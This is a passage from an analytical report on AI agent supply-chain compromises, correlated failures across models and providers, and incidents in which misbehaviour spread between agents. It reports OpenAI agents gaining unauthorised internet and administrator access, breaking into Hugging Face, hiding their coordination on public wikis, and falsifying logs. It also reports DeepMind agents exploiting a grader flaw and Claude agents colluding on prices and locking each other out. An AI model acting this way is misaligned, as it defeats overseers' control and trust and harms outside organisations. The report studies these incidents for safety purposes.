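- **24 March:** The attackers uploaded the two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's own source code remained clean.

The account of the fourth step is the company's current understanding, which its founders describe in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause. Dholakia and Jaff name three weaknesses: all stages of the build shared one environment, the publishing credentials were long-lived, and the build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version.

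The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole credentials, including cloud keys and database passwords, from the computers they were installed on. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told affected users to treat every credential on those computers as compromised. A company's exposure therefore depended more on what else it kept on those computers than on what it used LiteLLM for.

LiteLLM says the danger lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI, the registry that isolated the package, says it lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's timeline is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and PyPI isolated the package itself.

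In that time, users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times over the same period. PyPI compared the two totals and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The 119,000 figure is a count of downloads, not computers, and one automated system may download a package many times a day.

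On 27 March, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, also appeared on PyPI. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both packages to a campaign that had already moved from Trivy to npm packages and to KICS, another security scanner. Stolen credentials let the attackers publish malicious versions of more packages, which stole more credentials. The campaign was therefore a cascade in the strict sense, whereas most ClawHavoc victims had installed a malicious skill directly.

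A dependency graph like the one in the insurance example would not have shown this path. LiteLLM does not contain Trivy and works without it. The link between them was a credential that happened to be accessible while Trivy ran. A map of how far a compromise can spread should therefore also include the tools that build each component and the credentials those tools can access.

### Lists of components

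A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions. On 24 March, a company with up-to-date SBOMs could have searched them for the two bad versions of LiteLLM and found the agents that got the package indirectly. An SBOM cannot show that a component is bad, so someone has to identify the bad component first.

Ordinary tools for producing software bills of materials (SBOMs) do poorly on skills. Jia and colleagues tested five, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false dependencies. The best scored 0.25, while the researchers' own program scored 0.95. The ordinary tools look only for packages, and skills often list even those in plain English. Newer formats cover more than packages. CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM standard, now includes AI components, and Jia and colleagues' SkillBOM also records skills and external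 services.

A better list format cannot supply missing information. Only 20% of the skills in the study stated a version, and 59% shared their name with another skill, nearly always one with different contents, so the entry "weather skill" might match dozens of unrelated files. The list also goes out of date as soon as an agent installs something new. A list of what LiteLLM contains might not mention Trivy, because Trivy ran only while the company was building LiteLLM.

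### Version pinning and lockfiles

Pinning means setting the installer to use one exact version of a component instead of the newest. A lockfile pins every component, including those that other components require, and records a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different hash.

This defence stops a trusted component from becoming malicious through an update, as LiteLLM did. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, had pinned its dependencies, and the company reports that the image's users were unaffected.

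Pinning a dependency to a version label doesn't guarantee that the code stays the same, because the repository's owner can point the label at different code. Many projects had pinned Trivy's GitHub component to a label such as 0.34. The attackers pointed 76 of the 77 labels at new, malicious code, and projects pinned to old, trusted versions received that code instead. The scans still ran and gave their normal results. Aqua Security now advises users to pin to the full hash, which nobody can redirect.

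Pinning also preserves whatever was wrong when the developer made the lockfile. If the pinned version was malicious, every later installation will be too, and a pinned component receives no security fixes until someone updates it. A lockfile also cannot keep a remote service from changing. The insurer can pin the software that contacts the weather service, but the service's operator can still change its answers or its tool descriptions.

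PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have avoided both compromised LiteLLM versions, which were available for less than three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, although some update tools exempt those. It helps only if somebody examines new versions during the wait. PyPI acted on LiteLLM after 13 reports from users. If everyone had waited, it would have been left to researchers who scan new releases to find the problem.

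Bhardwaj extends lockfiles to cover what each skill may access. A solver looks for a set of versions that meets every component's requirements and stays within these access limits, then records the result in a lockfile that is provably consistent with the limits. Solving takes a median of 27 milliseconds for a graph of 1,000 components, so speed is not an obstacle. But someone has to specify the limits, and a malicious payout skill could still do serious damage with the access to payments that it legitimately needs.

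### Signing

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Checking the signature exposes files altered after release or uploaded by an outsider without the key.

Signing could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, because the attackers bypassed the company's normal release process. PyPI supports attestations, which are signed records of which build process produced a release. If LiteLLM had used them, the malicious versions would have lacked them, but users would still have had to check for them. In the Trivy attack, GitHub had signed the original code changes and the forged ones had no signature, yet automated systems ran the forged code anyway.

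A signature does not protect users when the attacker controls the signing process. On 19 March, the attackers made Trivy's own release automation publish the malicious version, so any signature it applied would have been genuine and would have falsely reassured users who checked it. Signatures also do not help when the publisher is dishonest from the start. By the end of May, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it. Even if it had, a signature on one of the 677 packages from the busiest ClawHavoc account would have confirmed only that the package came from that account.

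Since the attack, LiteLLM and telnyx have both adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly. An attacker can no longer steal a credential and use it days later, but an attacker who controls the build system during a release could still use the credential before it expires.

### Registry screening

A registry can also check components before or after it lists them. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills judged harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily in case one changes.

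Screening works best against known dangers. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub: VirusTotal; a program that looks for risky patterns in code and text; and Nvidia's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess what a skill asks an agent to do. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three agreed on only 468. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector was much more likely to flag the skills that ClawHub called suspicious. Neither can replace the other, because VirusTotal mainly detects known malware and SkillSpector detects excessive power.

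These comparisons show where scanners disagree but not which is right, so Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience examine 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged any skill that raised a concern deserving human attention, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious. A language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal 25% and a pattern-based scanner 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample was drawn from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

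Combining the scanners does not solve the problem. If ClawHub sent human reviewers every skill flagged by at least one of the three, they would have to check 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that Xiong and Zhang compared. If it sent only those flagged by all three, they would check 446 and miss any harmful skill that only one or two scanners flagged. User feedback provides little help, since 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

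Bhardwaj proposes a method that aims to prove that a skill it approves cannot use more access than it declares, provided that the agent's software enforces those limits. In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, the method raised no false alarms and, judging by the reported scores, missed about 20 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj reports that the more complex part of the analysis, which tracks how information moves through a skill, caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

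A scanner can check only what is in the file. Tencent found a skill that had passed all of ClawHub's checks because it downloaded its harmful part from an outside server each time it ran. Koc and colleagues suggest running skills in an isolated environment and watching what they do, but say this would be expensive for a whole registry. Even this method could not have shown Tencent the original attack, because the server had already gone offline.

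## Why might many agents fail at the same moment?

The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached agents that had no contact with one another, because they had all installed the package. Agents can also fail together without an attacker, because they share a model or provider or tend to behave the same way. Correlated failures matter most to a company that uses extra agents as a safeguard, since the safeguard works only if the agents fail at different times.

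### Three checkers that share a mistake

Suppose the insurer has three agents check each payment and follows the majority, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all three are wrong in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%. The majority is then wrong 2.8% of the time, so adding the two extra agents removes almost three-quarters of the errors. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

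Most real cases lie between these extremes. If the agents act as one in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is wrong 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' errors, written ρ, is then 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Statisticians use ρ to estimate how many independent checkers a group of *n* is worth:

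effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three checkers with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Adding more soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 2 in this case.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model will share many errors, so developers often combine models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same errors. In one collection, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

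After the researchers accounted for other features, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistake more often.

Newer models also tend to be wrong on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong in about 2% of cases. It was wrong in 6.7%, which made the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

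The researchers also tested three Gemini models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Pair of models | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Two small open-weight models | 0.20 |
| One leading and one small open-weight model | 0.07 |

Combining leading models from different companies therefore made almost no difference. Independent judgments seem to help only if they are accurate enough. Adding small models brought in more independent judgments, but these were right only 66% of the time. A group of all 11 models was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

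Larger panels have done no better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. An insurer that pays automatically whenever its checkers agree would be relying on this kind of agreement.

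In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted the right answer. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a company may not know in advance which model will be best at its work.

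Models sometimes make the same error because a question is hard or the test is wrong, rather than because they share a blind spot. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the leading models found each case, the average correlation between those models fell from 0.47 to 0.28. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer, which the test marked wrong, and traces such agreement to flaws in the test.

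People also make the same mistakes as each other, though apparently less often than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research rather than from people who answered the same questions.

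### Agents that make the same choice

Shared habits can do more damage when agents act than when they answer test questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice, reports that models agree on trades without communicating. It also cites evidence that trading in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Agents that all sell at once could deepen a crash, as in Wang and Saxena's simulations.

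Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose the same name. In another, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar problems even though they could have warned one another.

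This lack of variety is harmful when agents compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. A single agent doing this would probably have been a nuisance, but the system became almost unusable because all of them chose the same approach.

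Similar agents can also remove competition. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. A buyer who compares quotes relies on the sellers to decide independently, much as the insurer relies on its checkers to do so.

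Groups also converged on wrong answers during discussion in a test where four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each fact that should have decided the choice was known to only one agent. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the problem was how the agents shared and weighed information. In the claims chain, the researcher might be the only agent that knows there was no storm, and might stop mentioning it once the others agree to pay.

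Anthropic expects agents in practice to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. The branch names and the job queue are also single examples, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

### Agents that obstruct one another

Agents can also disrupt a system because their goals conflict. To study this, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

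Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They undid one another's work, and some locked the others out of the server or disguised their own actions. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out.

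Greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful, since agents on the two Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. Even a truce did not guarantee that users got what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Using different models might have reduced the crowding in the job queue, but the three instructions would still have been incompatible, and someone would have had to decide which language to use.

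### When a provider goes down

Agents that rely on the same servers will stop together if those servers fail, even if the agents use different models and have compatible goals. According to OpenAI (2026), some users had trouble with ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July 2026.

The fault began at a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure. Its maintenance system applied routine work to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. Engineers had restored the region's connections by about 11:26. Then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a network with traffic, started up in other regions and dropped traffic there, causing a second wave of errors. A business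 that ran an agent on OpenAI's API could have been affected without having heard of the supplier.

A second model provider can help in such cases. Three days earlier, one OpenAI model had begun returning errors in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub rerouted traffic automatically and told users to pick another model in the meantime (GitHub, 2026).

Switching would have been harder on 3 September, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems the same morning. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). The times below are in UTC and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

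| Service | Began | Ended | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including its API and coding agent | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok, including its API | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

All three companies had trouble at the same time for 34 minutes. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to other companies that use the Memphis centre, but CircleID points out that the status reports do not establish a shared cloud or network failure. The overlap may have been a coincidence.

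Even a small shared cause of failure can lead to more simultaneous downtime than all the independent causes. Suppose two providers are each down for nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, they will be down together for an average of about 33 seconds a year. If just one of those nine hours comes from a failure in a network that both use, they will be down together for more than an hour.

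An outage at a cloud provider is one such shared cause. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 affected companies including Anthropic, Replit (which makes a coding agent) and Character (which makes chatbots). According to Google's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy update contained blank fields that the software could not handle. Google's systems copied the update around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region. Google had introduced the faulty code one region at a time, but this gradual release did not expose the fault because only a policy change of this kind could trigger it. Running backup agents in a second Google region would have given a customer little protection.

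Outages can also affect AI companies as ordinary customers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the users affected by a Microsoft outage in November that lasted over 24 hours. The outage mainly disrupted office services such as email and Teams, and Haranas does not say that either company's models stopped working.

### The case for sharing components

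A shared component can still be the better choice, because more people look after it and a single repair reaches everyone. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI released a configuration update that was incompatible with a service used for logins (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT, Codex and the API began returning errors. Engineers reversed the update, and service recovered 51 minutes after the trouble started. If each customer had run its own copy, each would have had to find and fix the fault separately.

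About an hour and a half later, OpenAI's deployment system automatically installed the same faulty update again because a bug had kept engineers from blocking it properly. The second disruption lasted 34 minutes. Because the system could send updates to everyone, it could spread a fault as widely as a repair.

Choosing models involves a similar trade-off between quality and variety. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real résumés. Firms hired the strongest applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than models chosen at random. But applicants were then more likely to be rejected by every firm. In a version with 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random,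 the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Suppose ten insurers each run their own form-reading software, which fails on four days a year. Together they lose 40 working days a year, but all ten almost never fail on the same day. If they switch to a better-maintained shared service that fails on one day a year, they lose only ten working days in total, but all ten insurers fail on the same day. The shared service is clearly better if ten simultaneous failures do ten times the harm of one, but it may be worse if all ten insurers rely on the same agency for temporary claims staff, which could cover for one of them but not for all ten on the day after a storm.

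## Which failures that spread between agents have been documented?

Agents that share a provider can fail together without communicating. Failures that agents pass to one another are harder to document, because someone has to show what each agent read and what it did next. Published records provide at least some of this evidence for three cases from 2026, two at OpenAI and one in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Unlike the compromises of ClawHub and LiteLLM, none of them began with a human attacker. For each case, it is useful to ask what failed first, what carried the failure, what amplified it, what stopped it, and how good the evidence is.

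### Notes on a package server

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Many agents in these sandboxes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server and a shared login credential. The agents worked on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not complete. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found similar notes and began writing their own, which the shared credential already allowed. The notes gradually became a message board.

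| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission, partly with the help of information from the board | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
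| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it became unavailable | Responders discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the server and withdrew the shared credential |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | Cybersecurity evaluations had resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found and shared login credentials, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | OpenAI did not know about the break-in |
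| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which pointed to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed signal. Responders identified the message board two weeks before the break-in. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff repaired the server, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations. They treated the outage as the failure of one component, although it was partly caused by agents working together.

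### How the second board grew

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they focused on the week beginning 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Its developers unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

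One agent with an impossible task started the main board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A mistaken belief helped to drive the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tasks. They held back these answers because they believed, from reading the test's published description, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Agents repeated this belief to newcomers, and hundreds of them tried to get round the check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers would have passed.

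The board also made some agents much more influential than others. One agent gave out about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it, sometimes through several intermediaries. Some agents sought out others that had little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. These experiments gave the group information that no agent could have gathered alone.

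### What stopped the attack, and what survived the clean-up

The attack ended in stages, not through a single decision by OpenAI. Many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access to its systems on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July. Its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

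The earlier clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, had failed to prevent a second board at least partly because deleting the notes did not remove what the main model involved had learned, and no server repair could have done so. OpenAI had trained that model while the first board existed. When the company later reviewed the training records, it found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing had increased sharply during one training run.

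Leftover files caused a similar problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to be active at the same time or exchange messages. The contaminated documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* similarly outlasted the assistants that wrote them.

### Did the agents corrupt one another?

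METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them soon took part, which is the strongest sign that misbehaviour spread. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they tended to help their peers.

But these agents were not a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% ever posted on the board. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such an agent may have been unusually easy to persuade, since the board offered a justification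 for what it was already doing. Anderson concludes that it is not yet clear how strong the spread is.

Many agents had the same model, the same training and the same kind of impossible task, and would probably have looked for shortcuts even without a board. Their inclination to cheat resembles a correlated failure. But the means of cheating clearly spread between agents, because one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and others used them. If OpenAI had cut the links between the agents, many might still have tried to cheat, but far fewer could have reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

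People also disagree about how far the case applies to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Neither point rules out a recurrence, because persistent agents can also be given impossible tasks outside security tests.

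The evidence for the week of the attack is unusually good because METR's team had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But the team had only six days on OpenAI's premises, could not run the main model itself, and had so much text to read that it left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though the cases the team found were small tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, this did not affect anything important to its conclusions.

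OpenAI's own account is the main source for the rest of the story, from the first notes in May to the alert on 19 July. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it.

### A wiki that became a message board

During the same weeks, other agents were doing something similar on the public internet. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been given questions to research on the web and were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them.

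*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki for software developers on 24 May. A human moderator removed the lists on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

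The agents' limits on writing to the web failed first. Answers and ways around other restrictions then spread from one agent to the next through the wiki. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, which made existing answers valuable, and each answer stayed on the page for later agents to find. The moderator's deletions at most slowed the agents. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on the wiki just before the edits stopped, so OpenAI probably ended the activity. The company has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

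Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the wiki is more informative, because the same behaviour appeared twice under different conditions. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the task was an ordinary web search. A hacking test with its safeguards removed, which may explain why agents broke into another company, cannot explain why agents started to pool their answers.

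This evidence and METR's have opposite strengths. The wiki's edit history is public, and the researchers released their data, so anyone can check what the agents posted. But outsiders cannot see the agents' reasoning and do not know how they chose this wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have learned where to look during training, as apparently happened with the package server, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

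Reuters soon reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites, many of them obscure. Examples in Fortune (2026) include about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and tens of thousands of visits to one page at Vanderbilt University. Those visits left the agents' queries, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read.

### A hundred mathematicians at Google DeepMind

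The third case arose in an experiment meant to study collaboration, not cheating. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes 100 agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a language that a computer can check. According to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind released the paper on 3 September 2026. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

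According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered a flaw that made the grader accept a false proof. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems, or one every 48 seconds.

The failure spread through the library, where agents that opened accepted proofs to learn good technique found fraudulent ones and copied the method. Competition made this worse, because each problem closed permanently once any agent had solved it. Honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on and could see that nobody punished the cheats. One of them concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff.

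The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

- 9% used the flaw without hesitation
- 5% refused at first and then joined in
- 24% refused and objected
- 62% never noticed what was happening

Only the 5% clearly changed their behaviour under the influence of others. The 9% may have been ready to cheat from the start, though most of them probably needed the library to learn how. In all, 14 agents used up every remaining problem. Counting only the affected agents would therefore make the cheating look minor, even though it ruined the whole second half of the work.

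Some of the agents that objected audited the library and warned others, and several filed bug reports with proposed repairs. One reproduced the flaw, declined to use it and announced it on the public board. At least one stopped proving theorems in protest. None of this halted the cheating, because the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that no human was watching. Agents kept submitting false proofs until there were no problems left.

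The shared library and board also let the objectors see what had gone wrong. The researchers take this as a reason to give agents open channels that people can audit, and see the objections as a promising basis for self-policing. OpenAI's agents also communicated freely, but at the time of writing Anderson knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the attack. Every agent in DeepMind's experiment had access to the library from the beginning, but if OpenAI's agents found the board because they were already trying to cheat, there may have been few potential objectors among them.

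Of the three cases, this one is the clearest evidence of spread. The researchers controlled the set-up and knew when the first false proof appeared. The behaviour also recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. But all 100 agents used the same model, and the rule that gave each problem to the first successful agent created strong pressure to copy. A company's agents may face much weaker pressure.

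### Accidents that did not spread

Many widely reported accidents involve only one agent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite being told to stop. It also lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds while repairing what should have been isolated copies of some software. Nobody has independently verified the second report. In that case, the main agent had started a second one, which deleted the files, but no further agent acted on the result.

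Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. The system did what its operators had designed it to do, so this case also isn't an example of a failure spreading between agents. A closer match comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a total that includes actions other than coordination between agents.

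Technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others between 11 and 17 November 2026. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026). Even if the outages had a common cause, they would be a correlated failure, not a cascade.

### What the incident counts include

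In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure, which came from unnamed sources, covered any time a leading model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, from slipping past a safeguard to creating a message board. It included both internal tests and real-world use, and both successful and failed attempts. Some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

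Such a total is less surprising because the companies run so many tests. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one test, which Anthropic had designed so that the agent could not succeed without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The total is therefore weak evidence of the risk in any one run, and it doesn't show how many incidents involved spread between agents.

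Other counts measure different things again.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's incident monitor | About 18,100 | AI incidents and hazards of every kind, drawn from news articles |
| AI Incident Database | 148 entries added from May to July 2026 | Harms of many kinds, including disputes about pricing and layoffs |
| METR's catalogue | 44 | Cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention |
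| Anthropic's review | 3 | Break-ins at outside organisations, found in more than 141,000 test runs |

None of these is a count of failures that spread between agents. The largest also shows how unreliable automatic counting can be. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the German wiki episode, which happened in 2026. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to 2024, and the one in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to 2023.

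The three break-ins in the last row became known only because Anthropic went back through its records (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). A company that did not keep or reread its test records would have reported none.

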